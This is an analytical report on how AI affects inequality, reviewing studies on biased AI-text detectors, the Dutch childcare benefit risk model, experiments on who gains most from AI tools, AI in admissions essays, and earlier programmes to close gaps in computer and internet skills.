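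Safeguards can return money even after a person has fallen for a scam. In one FTC example, an older person wired $49,500 after a fake Microsoft warning but reported it quickly, and the recipient's bank froze the full amount. In 2024 an FBI team asked banks to stop transfers in 2,651 cases and froze $469 million of the $651.5 million involved, or 72%. But those cases covered only about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI that year. Cryptocurrency payments are usually much harder to reverse, and complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 56% of the losses that people over 60 reported in 2025. Getting money back depends on knowing whom to call, calling immediately, and having paid by a method that can be stopped.

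### Essays that software mistook for AI writing

A student accused of cheating with AI may never have used it. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven programs designed to detect AI-written text. They used 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the programs wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

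Most of these programs measured how predictable each word was from the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, but so do people with a small vocabulary. To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, and the error rate fell to about 12%. When they had it simplify the word choice in the American essays, the rate rose to about 57%. A student could therefore avoid a false accusation of using AI by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of an essay.

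The comparison was small, and the two groups differed in age and writing task as well as first language. Later tests have been much more favourable to detectors. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), researchers at the testing organisation ETS, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported in 2023 that it wrongly flagged 1.4% of longer texts by English learners and 1.3% of those by native speakers. Turnitin has an interest in this result, but the ETS study shows that bias is not inevitable. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to detectors in general, though a teacher who pastes an essay into an unknown free website may still be using a bad detector.

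The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on a detector's false alarm rate. Suppose students used AI to write 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90 of those. At a false alarm rate of 1.4%, it also flags about 13 honest students, so roughly one accusation in eight is false. At a rate of 61%, it flags 549, and about six accusations in seven are false. Even a low rate can produce many false flags. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, it calculated that an error rate of 1% would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before.

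The student has no chance to catch the detector's error before being accused, and cannot learn to write in richer English by the deadline. Once accused, the student has to prove that they did not use AI. In a plagiarism case, both sides can compare the essay with its alleged source, but a detector's score gives them no source to compare. Drafts and a word processor's record of changes are probably the best evidence. AI literacy could help, because a student who knows that detectors make mistakes has a reason to keep these records and to question the score. The student must also argue the case to a teacher or a committee, which is harder in a second language. The 2023 detectors were least likely to falsely flag the students who could argue most fluently.

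### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

In the Netherlands, thousands of parents had to repay childcare benefits after the tax authority wrongly treated them as fraudsters or punished small mistakes as fraud. From 2013, the authority scored applications with a risk model trained on past cases, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model based its scores partly on whether applicants were Dutch citizens, and that the officials who reviewed flagged applications were not told why the scores were high. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

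The model was only part of the cause of the affair. It selected whom to check, and people and laws determined what happened next. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, without needing a risk score. Until 2019, the authority and the courts read the law as all or nothing. In a simplified example, a parent who received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid the last €100 of their own share might have to return the full €10,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused ordinary payment plans to those it accused of intent or gross negligence.

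Understanding AI would have spared hardly any parents, since applicants did not know that a model had scored them, though more careful paperwork would have spared some. The official who reviewed the file was in a better position to catch a mistake, but without the reasons for the score, even a sceptical official could not tell whether it reflected something suspicious or only the applicant's foreign nationality.

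Every parent had the right to appeal, first to the tax authority itself, then to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. But the authority left objections unanswered for long periods and withheld documents or heavily redacted them. Parents who got past these obstacles could still lose, because the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Before then, a good lawyer could help a family get its file and meet its deadlines but usually could not change how the courts interpreted the law.

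Parents made progress when other people took up many of their cases at once. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran one of the suspected childminding agencies, represented many of its clients and saw a pattern of treatment across their files that no single parent could have seen. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. Journalists and two members of parliament then forced the release of more documents. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By then it had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but parents still had to apply for the money.

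## Who gains from using AI

The gains from AI are also unequal, and experimental results seem to conflict on who gains more. In some experiments, the weakest workers or writers improved most and partly caught up with the rest. In others, people who were already doing well, or who already knew how to use a chatbot, moved further ahead.

"Gain" can also mean several things. A call-centre agent may solve more problems without earning more, and an applicant may write a better essay and still be less likely to get a place.

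### When weaker performers gain most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. During text chats with customers, an AI tool suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced among them about 30% more. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

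Suppose a weak agent resolves two problems an hour and a strong one resolves three. If the weak agent improves by 30% and the strong one doesn't improve, the gap shrinks from 1 problem an hour to 0.4.

The tool was trained on the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents, so it could suggest answers that experienced agents already knew. Agents who had used it kept some of their improvement during outages, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions. *The Emerging Generative Artificial Intelligence Divide in the United States* (2024) cites this narrowing of the gap between novices and experienced workers, but warns that people who never use such tools will miss the benefit.

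Writing experiments have also found that AI helps less skilled writers most. In Noy and Zhang (2023), professionals given ChatGPT for short writing tasks finished about 40% faster and wrote better texts than those without it. Those who had written worst without ChatGPT improved most. In a 2025 experiment in the journal *AI & Society*, students each wrote one essay with AI and one without. Software analysis of the essays showed that everyone benefited, but the less skilled writers benefited more. The skilled writers did not appear to use AI in more sophisticated ways.

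Having each student write one essay with AI and one without is a good design because it compares students with themselves. It can still exaggerate the gains of weak writers if they are identified by their unaided essay. Some students will have written that essay on a bad day and would have done better on the next one even without AI.

### When skill or past success pays off

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some owners a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The mentor made no difference on average. But it raised revenue and profits by just over 15% for owners whose businesses were already doing well, while results were about 8% worse for those whose businesses were doing badly. If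 a successful business had been earning twice as much as a struggling one, these effects would leave it earning about 2.5 times as much.

The struggling owners did use the mentor. Otis and colleagues first suggested that these owners had asked for help with harder problems. A later analysis found little difference in the questions owners asked or the advice they received, and pointed instead to which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Both explanations come from searching the data after the experiment, so they are less certain than the main result.

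In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), Anand and Idan tested whether grades predict who learns more with AI. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. Everyone then took an exam with one page of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

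The students who gained most from ChatGPT were good at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers, a skill Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Beginners gained more than others, but only if they had this skill. Students with higher grades or better scores on a test beforehand did not benefit significantly more than other students.

This is the most direct support so far for the idea that AI literacy matters more than ordinary academic ability, but it is shaky because Anand and Idan give conflicting accounts of how they measured the skill. When describing the survey, they list it among the abilities students rated in themselves, but in the results section they say that students did not rate it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. A self-rating would partly measure confidence.

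The students who finished also differed from those who started. Twenty dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine from the group with it, and the analysis covers only people who took the final exam. If the twenty were mostly struggling, their absence makes ordinary study look better than it is, but if they were able students who were bored, it makes ordinary study look worse. With about 150 students left, the lack of a significant link with grades is weak evidence that no link exists. The students who knew least at the start did not seem to get any extra benefit from ChatGPT.

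*The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia*, a World Bank article, concludes from assessments in Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye that students with strong digital and critical thinking skills benefit more from AI. It gives no measure of how much more. It also calls for randomised trials before governments introduce these tools nationally, which is sound advice because the essay experiment points to the opposite conclusion about who benefits more.

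### How much the task leaves to the user

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants had very different tasks. In the call centre, customers told the agent what was wrong, and the tool suggested replies without the agent having to ask. Business owners in Kenya had to decide which problem to ask about and which suggestions were worth spending money on. AI may therefore help weaker performers most when the task is already clear, and stronger performers most when people have to work out what to ask and judge the advice.

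| Study | Goal set in advance? | Tool built for the job? | What the user had to decide | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Yes | Yes | Whether to use a suggested reply | Weaker agents |
| Student essays | Yes | No | What to ask for and what to keep | Weaker writers |
| Kenyan businesses | No, beyond making money | Yes | Which problem to raise and which advice to follow | Stronger businesses |
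| Self-study | Partly, since an exam followed | No | What to ask, in what order, and what to believe | Students skilled with AI |

Whether a tool has relevant local knowledge may matter more than whether it was built for the job. The customer-support tool was trained on thousands of conversations about the same products, but the Kenyan mentor had little information about a particular shop beyond what its owner typed. Being built for the job does not explain the pattern by itself, because weak businesses did worse with the mentor, a purpose-built business adviser, while weak writers did well with AI that was not designed for their essays.

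The results fit better with the explanation that a fixed goal helps weaker people gain from AI. The studies in which weaker people gained most gave participants a specific task, and the Kenyan experiment did not. But a specific task also leaves people with fewer choices to make, so these studies cannot show whether having a goal or having fewer choices matters more.

The Texas experiment partly tests this explanation, because some beginners received a list of essential topics and an order in which to study them. They had the same goal and the same chatbot as other beginners but fewer decisions to make about what to ask. Their average score was 45%, against 38% for those without the list, and the spread of scores was about a third smaller. The list seemed to help most where skill with AI was low. This is consistent with the explanation, although both results fell just short of the usual standard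 for statistical significance. A different group of beginners had to study an extra hour a day and did no better (37%).

The essay results are harder to explain, because the students wrote their own prompts and skilled writers might have been expected to write better ones. One possible reason skilled writers gained less is that a chatbot can write a decent essay from even a basic prompt. If a weak writer would score 50 alone, a strong writer 80 and the chatbot 75, submitting the chatbot's essay would raise the weak writer's score by 25 points and lower the strong writer's by 5. Scores converge because everyone submits similar work. The same effect could explain why the best customer-support agents' work got slightly worse.

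This convergence requires users to benefit from the AI's ability when they talk to it. In the Oxford medical trial they did not, because they left out symptoms and failed to recognise the right suggestion. A chatbot that can do a task well therefore helps weak users most when they can pass on its answer unchanged, and much less when the answer depends on what they tell it.

This explanation was fitted to a few studies after their results were known. A proper test would give the same people the same tool and randomly vary whether someone else chose the goal and the questions.

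### Knowing the subject when AI writes the code

Programming is a good place to look for this difference because AI now does much of the technical work, but a person usually decides what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a version of the company's Claude model that writes and runs software. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of the decisions on how to do it.

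People without software jobs did almost as well as software professionals when coding with AI. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related jobs ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. An accountant may know nothing about Python but still know exactly which rules a bookkeeping program has to enforce.

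Knowledge of the task itself was associated with larger differences. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value.

| Outcome | Novices at the task | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code, among failing or troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

Novices failed completely in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% or 9% for more experienced people. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

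Part of the link between expertise and success probably comes from how they were measured. Claude rated each person's expertise from the same transcript that it used to judge success. It treated repeated corrections of the user as one sign of a novice, and sessions with many corrections are also more likely to go badly. The non-programmers were also unusual, since a lawyer who chooses to use a coding tool is probably more comfortable with technology than most lawyers. These results suggest that AI is narrowing the gap between programmers and other people who know their subject, but they do not show how a typical office worker would do.

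### Do people get better with practice?

If people learn to use AI by using it, early users could keep an advantage even after everyone has access. Anthropic's March report *Learning curves* (2026) examined a million Claude conversations sampled from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

| Comparison | Advantage of longer-term users in success rate |
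|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrow kind of task | about 3 points |
| Also allowing for country, purpose and choice of model | about 4 points |

The report's summary instead gives longer-term users' success rate as 10% higher, which makes their advantage sound larger than the 5 percentage points in the analysis. The second row compares people who asked for help with the same kind of task, such as corporate financial analysis. Longer-term users bring somewhat different tasks, so their advantage is smaller in this comparison, but it does not disappear.

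Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use AI by using it. Longer-term users more often went back and forth with Claude to improve a result, and less often just told it what to do. They also used it more for work. These habits could come from practice, but early users were probably more technical from the start. Comparing longer-term and newer users on the same task does not remove that difference, because an experienced financial analyst and a student can both ask about the value of a company.

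People who get poor results are also more likely to leave. In a hypothetical example, half of all new users succeed in 50% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 80%, and nobody improves. New users average 65%. If 40% of the less successful users and 80% of the more successful ones remain after six months, those who remain average 70%. Their departures alone would produce the full 5-point advantage. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and hopes to separate them from learning as it collects more data. The clearest way would be to follow the same people from their first week, including those who later quit.

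Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it could not see what happened afterwards. It might have counted a conversation as a success when a newcomer accepted a wrong answer and as a failure when an experienced user noticed the mistake and complained, which would understate the advantage of experience. But experienced users may also write clearer requests, which make it easier to see that a reply meets them, and this would overstate the advantage. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether experienced users catch more errors.

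Early experience with AI varies by place. Adjusted for population, the 20 countries that use Claude most accounted for 48% of use in February 2026, up from 45% in Anthropic's earlier data. Within the United States, differences between states were shrinking. The top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026, and the top ten's share fell from 40% to 38% between the company's two latest reports. If every state used Claude equally, the top ten would account for about 20%.

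Convergence between states has slowed, and Anthropic now estimates that they would take five to nine years to reach roughly equal use, up from two to five. These figures cover only Anthropic's products, and people in a place with little Claude use may use ChatGPT a lot. Differences in use matter for inequality mainly if practice makes people better at using AI. If early users were more skilled to begin with, a late start puts a country or state at much less of a disadvantage.

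### Better essays and fewer admissions

University applications show how AI can improve a person's work without benefiting that person. In the United States, applicants usually write personal essays, and richer applicants can pay someone to help. Chatbots offer some of that help for free.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI, but in 2025 a detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones). Essays improved markedly after ChatGPT appeared, especially those by international applicants. The improvement was mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and less in content.

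Even so, applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. The table shows how much lower their chance of admission was in 2023 and 2024. The last column multiplies each estimate by 2.32, the average number of AI-written essays among applicants who used AI.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference per AI-written essay | Difference for the average AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.7 points | −17.9 points |
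| Grades, experience, references and other details | −1.5 points | −3.5 points |
| The same details and the quality of the essays | −2.6 points | −6.0 points |

Most of the raw difference arose because AI users had weaker applications in other ways. The second row is the best estimate of whether using AI helped applicants, since it includes the benefit of better writing. The third row compares essays of similar quality, so it comes closer to the penalty for sounding like AI. Together, the two rows suggest that better writing offset about 2.5 of the 6 points that AI users lost. AI users may still have differed from other applicants in ways not recorded in their files.

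The university did not run essays through a detector, but its staff could partly recognise AI writing. The study's detector agreed on 68% of the essays that staff thought were more likely AI than human. Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Applicants can therefore lose marks for using AI, or because a reader wrongly suspects that they did.

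Isley and colleagues compare applicants by nationality, not income. The best evidence on income is *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), in which Lee, Borchers and colleagues studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They counted applicants who received fee waivers as poorer. Estimated AI use rose sharply in every group in 2024, but most among these applicants. This fits the hope that AI can give poorer applicants help they could not otherwise get.

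However, Lee and colleagues found that greater AI use was associated with a larger fall in the predicted chance of admission for poorer applicants than for richer ones with similar academic records. Richer applicants may have had a teacher or paid adviser to rewrite the parts that sounded artificial. Poorer applicants may have relied on AI for more of the essay, or used it when they were short of time. The association does not prove that AI use lowered anyone's chances.

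These results contradict the expectation that free writing help will make admissions fairer. Because places are limited, the average applicant's chance would not change if AI improved every essay equally. Similarly, in the courts, complaints that looked AI-written had more citations but failed sooner.

### Which workers say they benefit

AI users with better-paid jobs and more education are more likely to say that it makes them productive. *Who Benefits from AI?*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) think tank, reports Census Bureau figures by income and education. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports Gallup figures by position and type of work.

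| AI users who say it makes them more productive or efficient | More advantaged group | Less advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Over $150,000: 53% | Under $25,000: 30% |
| Education | Bachelor's degree: 52% | High school only: 31% |
| Position | Leaders: about 70% | Staff who manage nobody: just over 50% |
| Type of work | Management, health care and technology: about 60% | Service jobs: 45% |

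These figures are consistent with the customer-support study, even though they seem to contradict it. That study compared weak and strong agents in the same job with the same tool. The surveys compare people in different jobs, and a manager who writes emails and reports all day has more work for a chatbot than a waiter does. AI can therefore make workers within an occupation more equal while widening the differences between occupations.

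Gains also depend on the employer. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that employees report larger gains when AI fits the systems they already use and their managers support it. Individual workers have little control over either. People who work at an AI company report the largest gains. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic's staff said that, on a task suited to AI, it cut the time needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Anthropic's staff probably know the tools better, but they also do work that suits AI well and have an obvious reason to think highly of it.

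All these surveys rely on people's own judgement of their productivity. People in the logic experiment overrated their results with ChatGPT, and workers may do the same. If well-paid workers are more likely to do this, some of the reported difference between groups is not real.

Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), based on more than 17,000 workers, measures overall job quality rather than the time AI saves. A quality job must do well enough on pay and benefits, safety and respect, chances to develop, a say in decisions, and control over hours. By this standard, 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly have a quality job, compared with 32% of those who never use it. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that users describe gains in speed and creativity but are more likely to have good jobs already. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant,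 2026) concludes that the benefits have gone mainly to people likely to hold upper-level positions, while more than half of employees have not used AI at work.

The 20-point difference does not show that AI improves jobs, since good employers may be more likely to pay for AI tools and give people time to learn them. The definition of a good job also makes some overlap with AI use likely, because having a say in decisions includes influence over how an employer introduces technology. Age is an unlikely explanation. Young adults use chatbots most, but Jobs for the Future (2026), the non-profit that leads the study, reports that the youngest workers have worse jobs than average. More than 11,000 people answered the survey in both 2025 and 2026, so researchers could check whether those who started using AI between the two surveys were more likely to move into a good job.

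### Who keeps the gain

When a worker produces more with AI, the employer decides how to use the gain. If a team of customer-support agents can resolve 15% more problems, the company could raise their pay, hire fewer people, or keep the savings. A weak agent who improves by 30% has a stronger case for a raise than before. An excellent agent may have a weaker one, because colleagues can now do nearly as well using suggestions that the tool learned partly from that agent's work.

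Evidence on pay and careers is thin. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 American workers in which 9% reported a promotion linked to AI since 2023 and 6% said they had moved into a job that AI had created. Workers who reported a promotion may have earned it through skill with AI, or employers may have given the tools to people they already planned to promote.

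In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that 86% reported working faster and 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. Those who most often handed whole tasks to AI were the most optimistic about their pay in the coming year. But these were regular users forecasting their own pay, and about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic did not ask whether their pay had risen.

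## What narrowed earlier gaps in computer and internet skills

Long before chatbots appeared, governments and charities gave away computers, ran courses for older people and taught schoolchildren to recognise false news. Researchers tested several of these programmes in randomised trials. Other gaps closed because the technology spread, without any programme.

### What counts as narrowing a gap

A programme can improve everybody's skills and leave the gap as wide as before. In this invented example, the less skilled half of a population averages 40 out of 100 on a test, and the more skilled half 70.

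| What the programme does | Less skilled | More skilled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Helps everyone equally | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Helps the more skilled most | 45 | 85 | 40 |
| Helps the less skilled most | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Reaches only the less skilled | 50 | 70 | 20 |

To narrow the gap, less skilled people must gain more than others, or the programme must reach only them and actually work.

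A course open to everyone can widen the gap if more skilled people enrol at higher rates. Suppose a course adds 10 points to the score of anyone who takes it, and 60% of the more skilled group enrol but only 20% of the less skilled group. Their average scores rise by 6 and 2 points, so the gap grows by 4. An easy test can hide this widening or make a gap seem to shrink. If the two groups start at 70 and 40 on a test with a maximum score of 80, a programme that teaches everyone 20 points' worth of skill would appear to cut the gap from 30 points to 20.

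### Gaps that closed as the internet spread

American women caught up with men in internet use within a few years. In *Gender and the Internet*, Ono and Zavodny (2003) analysed several surveys from 1997 to 2001 and found that women were significantly less likely than men to use the internet in the mid-1990s, but that the difference had disappeared by 2000. ClickZ's *Women Use Web to Change Social Landscape* describes a Pew survey which found that more than 9 million women had gone online for the first time within a six-month period, bringing their numbers level with men's.

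Women who were online still used the internet less often and less intensively than men. Ono and Zavodny nevertheless saw little reason for concern about inequality between the sexes. Hargittai and Shafer (2006) objected that a shrinking gap in access does not justify that conclusion. They were right that counting users cannot show whether inequality remained, but less frequent use does not prove less skill either. In Hargittai's earlier test of 54 internet users, men and women did about equally well.

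Sharing a home probably helped close the gender gap, since a man's wife or daughter could often use the computer he bought. The gap between rich and poor families, who do not share computers, lasted longer. *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) cites US government figures from 2010, when 27% of children aged 10 to 17 still had no computer with an internet connection at home. Households without computers were much poorer and less educated than the rest.

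Older Americans have also been catching up. Czaja, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Technology for Engaging Aging Adults*, cite Pew figures in which internet use among people aged 65 and over rose from 63% in 2015 to 75%, and home broadband from 40% to 64%. Some of this rise came from people who were already online when they turned 65. An age gap can therefore close even if many of the people originally left out never get online.

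### Free computers

Fairlie and Robinson tested whether giving poorer children a computer would help them at school. Their experiment included 1,123 pupils who had no computer at home, mostly aged 12 or 13, at 15 Californian schools. In late autumn, the researchers gave refurbished PCs worth about $400 to $500 each to 559 randomly chosen pupils. The others got one at the end of the school year, after the final measurements. Nobody received any training.

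By then, 81% of the pupils given a free computer and 26% of the control group reported having a computer. A control group was necessary because some families bought a computer without the programme's help. Pupils with a free computer used computers for about 2.5 hours more a week than the control group. They spent more time on schoolwork, but also on games and social networking.

Giving pupils free computers did not measurably improve their computer skills. At the end of the year, 707 pupils said whether they knew how to do six things, such as email a file, create a folder or enter a formula in a spreadsheet. Pupils in the control group said they knew how to do half of these on average, and those with free computers scored 1 percentage point higher. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 5 points higher. Grades and test scores did not improve either, and no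 group of pupils clearly benefited more than the others.

Everyone in the experiment lacked a computer at first, so any gain in skills from receiving one would have narrowed the gap with classmates who already had one. There was little or no gain, at least in these self-reported skills. The computers came without free internet access, and only 42% of the pupils who received one had a connection at home by the end of the year.

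In *The effects of home access to technology on computer skills*, Fairlie (2012) analysed an experiment that gave free computers to low-income students at a two-year community college. The computers raised the share of students with high-level computer skills by 17 percentage points. Young, female, minority and poorer students seemed to gain most, which would also narrow gaps within the group. But the experiment had only 286 participants, so comparisons between subgroups are rough.

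College students may have had more use for the computers than schoolchildren, who reported less than three hours of homework a week. The two experiments also measured skill differently, so age may not explain their different results. *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings* followed the college students for seven years and found no evidence that their new skills raised their earnings.

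The largest test of free equipment took place in Peru, which bought about 900,000 laptops through One Laptop per Child. The XO laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books. They did not run Windows, and most of the rural schools had no internet. In *Technology and Child Development*, an early evaluation of 318 schools, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) found that the programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 within 15 months but had no effect on academic achievement or enrolment.

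*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether schools needed more time to benefit from laptops. It followed a different set of 531 rural primary schools for ten years, 296 of which the government had randomly assigned to receive laptops from 2009. It still found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. There was some evidence that slightly fewer pupils in the schools assigned laptops moved up to the next grade each year.

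Pupils did learn to use the laptops. A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, which Cueto and colleagues (2024) describe in an earlier version of the paper, tested three kinds of digital skill. Pupils in schools with the programme scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on using the XO laptop, which put the average pupil ahead of about two-thirds of the control group. Their advantage on ordinary PCs was only 0.17 standard deviations and could have been due to chance, and they had no advantage in using the internet.

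*Home Computers and Child Outcomes* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result from a trial in Lima that gave about 1,000 primary-school pupils XO laptops to use at home. The pupils scored almost a full standard deviation higher on using the XO but no higher on using Windows or the internet. When Malamud, Cueto and colleagues added home internet access in Lima, children with access became more proficient than those with only a laptop, but their schoolwork did not improve.

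Children therefore learned to use the XO laptop, but the skill carried over poorly to other systems. This weakens the case that the programme narrowed a gap. It reached some of Peru's poorest children, but richer children's advantage had been in using ordinary computers and the internet, not the XO.

Teachers did not ensure that students who had laptops learned to use them well. About 63% of teachers in the programme's schools reported some training with the XO laptops, compared with 28% in the control schools, but their own digital skills were no better. They used computers in class for only about 0.8 hours more a week. According to the Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, academic gains from technology in other developing countries have often come from structured programmes, such as extra guided lessons after school.

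### Training and support for older adults

PRISM, a computer system for older people with email, games, a calendar and links to vetted websites, came with much more help. Its trial enrolled 300 Americans aged 65 to 98 who lived alone and had hardly used a computer in the previous three months (Czaja, Moxley and Rogers, 2021, *Social Support, Isolation, Loneliness, and Health Among Older Adults*). About 89% had household incomes below $30,000, and 39% had no education beyond high school.

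The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One received a computer with PRISM for a year and training in how to use it. The other received a binder with similar content on paper. *Testing a digitally administered intervention to increase social participation* reports that after six months, computer proficiency had improved much more in the PRISM group, by 1.11 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal distribution, this would put the average PRISM participant ahead of about 87% of the control group. The benefits for social support (0.28) and loneliness (0.17) were much smaller.

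PRISM meets the criterion for narrowing a gap because it admitted only people with very little computer experience, and they learned a great deal. Within the PRISM group, those who started with the lowest proficiency used the system slightly more than the others. However, people who volunteer for a year-long computer trial are probably more willing to learn than other novices their age.

The trial could not separate the training from the computer or the special software, since the control group received none of them. A second trial, PRISM 2.0, tested the software by itself. It included 245 people aged 64 to 99 in rural areas, senior housing and assisted living. Everyone received a tablet with internet access, but only some of the tablets had the PRISM software. Both groups got the same support:

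- three individual training sessions with practice homework;
- a manual, a help card and technical help;
- calls after one week, one month, three months and seven months;
- an extra call if they stopped using the tablet for three weeks.

Both groups became more proficient with mobile devices within six months, although Czaja and colleagues had expected the special software to give people an advantage. In rural areas and senior housing, both groups also reported less loneliness. This suggests that support mattered more than the software. It does not prove that support was essential, because no group received a tablet without it and some people might have improved anyway. Participants also rated their own proficiency. They were inexperienced with computers but not especially poorly educated, since about 45% had at least a bachelor's degree.

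In Singapore, a programme called Project Wire Up sought out poorer people and taught them at home, usually for three months. According to *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a 2025 review, the programme improved the digital literacy of its older participants. Home visits are expensive, but they mean people don't have to find a course and travel to it.

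Judging information is a different skill from operating a device. MediaWise for Seniors, a stand-alone online course of about an hour, taught older Americans to check claims before believing them. One of its main techniques was lateral reading, or opening a new browser tab to see what other sources say. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) compared 143 people who took the course in autumn 2020 with 238 who did not. Both groups judged six headlines at the start and six different ones at the end.

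| | Course, before | Course, after | No course, before | No course, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged headlines correctly | 64% | 85% | 55% | 57% |
| Looked headlines up | 4% | 71% | 3% | 2% |

The people who took the course improved on both true headlines (from 52% to 88%) and false ones (from 75% to 82%), so they had not simply become more suspicious. Much of the improvement probably came from looking headlines up. Snopes, a fact-checking website, had already investigated the items all the headlines came from, so people could often find the answer with a quick search.

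Moore and Hancock did not assign people to the course at random. Those who took it had chosen to, while the comparison group came from a survey company. The results were similar when they compared course-takers only with the 80 people in the comparison group who said they would be interested in such a course. But expressing interest takes less motivation than finishing an hour of lessons. They also tested people only once after the course, immediately after it ended, when participants remembered the techniques and knew what they were expected to do.

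The course may have widened the gap among older people in recognising false news, since those who took it were already 9 percentage points more accurate than the comparison group and finished 28 points ahead. If older people are generally worse at this than younger people, reaching many of them would still narrow the gap between age groups. To narrow the gap among older people, the course would have to attract those who were doing worst.

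### Teaching people to judge news

Tips are the cheapest form of media literacy teaching. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips for recognising false news on people in the United States and India. The tips helped Americans and highly educated Indians distinguish true headlines from false ones, but did not help people in a rural Indian sample. If education explains the difference, the tips would widen the gap between more and less educated Indians. The Indian samples also differed in other ways, so education may not be the whole explanation.

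*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* cites evidence that some of the benefit from tips can last for several weeks, which suggests that people learn something rather than just become more attentive for a few minutes. But the lesson tested in that paper made people more sceptical of accurate cancer news as well as inaccurate news. Moore and Hancock report that the tips Guess tested had a similar side effect.

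Personal feedback may make general advice about fake news more effective. Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, ran a trial in urban Pakistan with people who had low digital literacy. A video with general advice had no significant effect. When the researchers added feedback on how each person had previously responded to fake news, people became 0.14 standard deviations better at identifying it. That is a small gain, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to just above the 55th. The trial is only moderate evidence that the feedback made the difference, because the video alone may have had an effect too small to detect.

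Two trials in India suggest that longer teaching can work where a single lesson does not. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person training in an experiment with 1,224 participants during the 2019 election campaign. Moore and Hancock cite the experiment as evidence that such training may not improve people's ability to detect misinformation.

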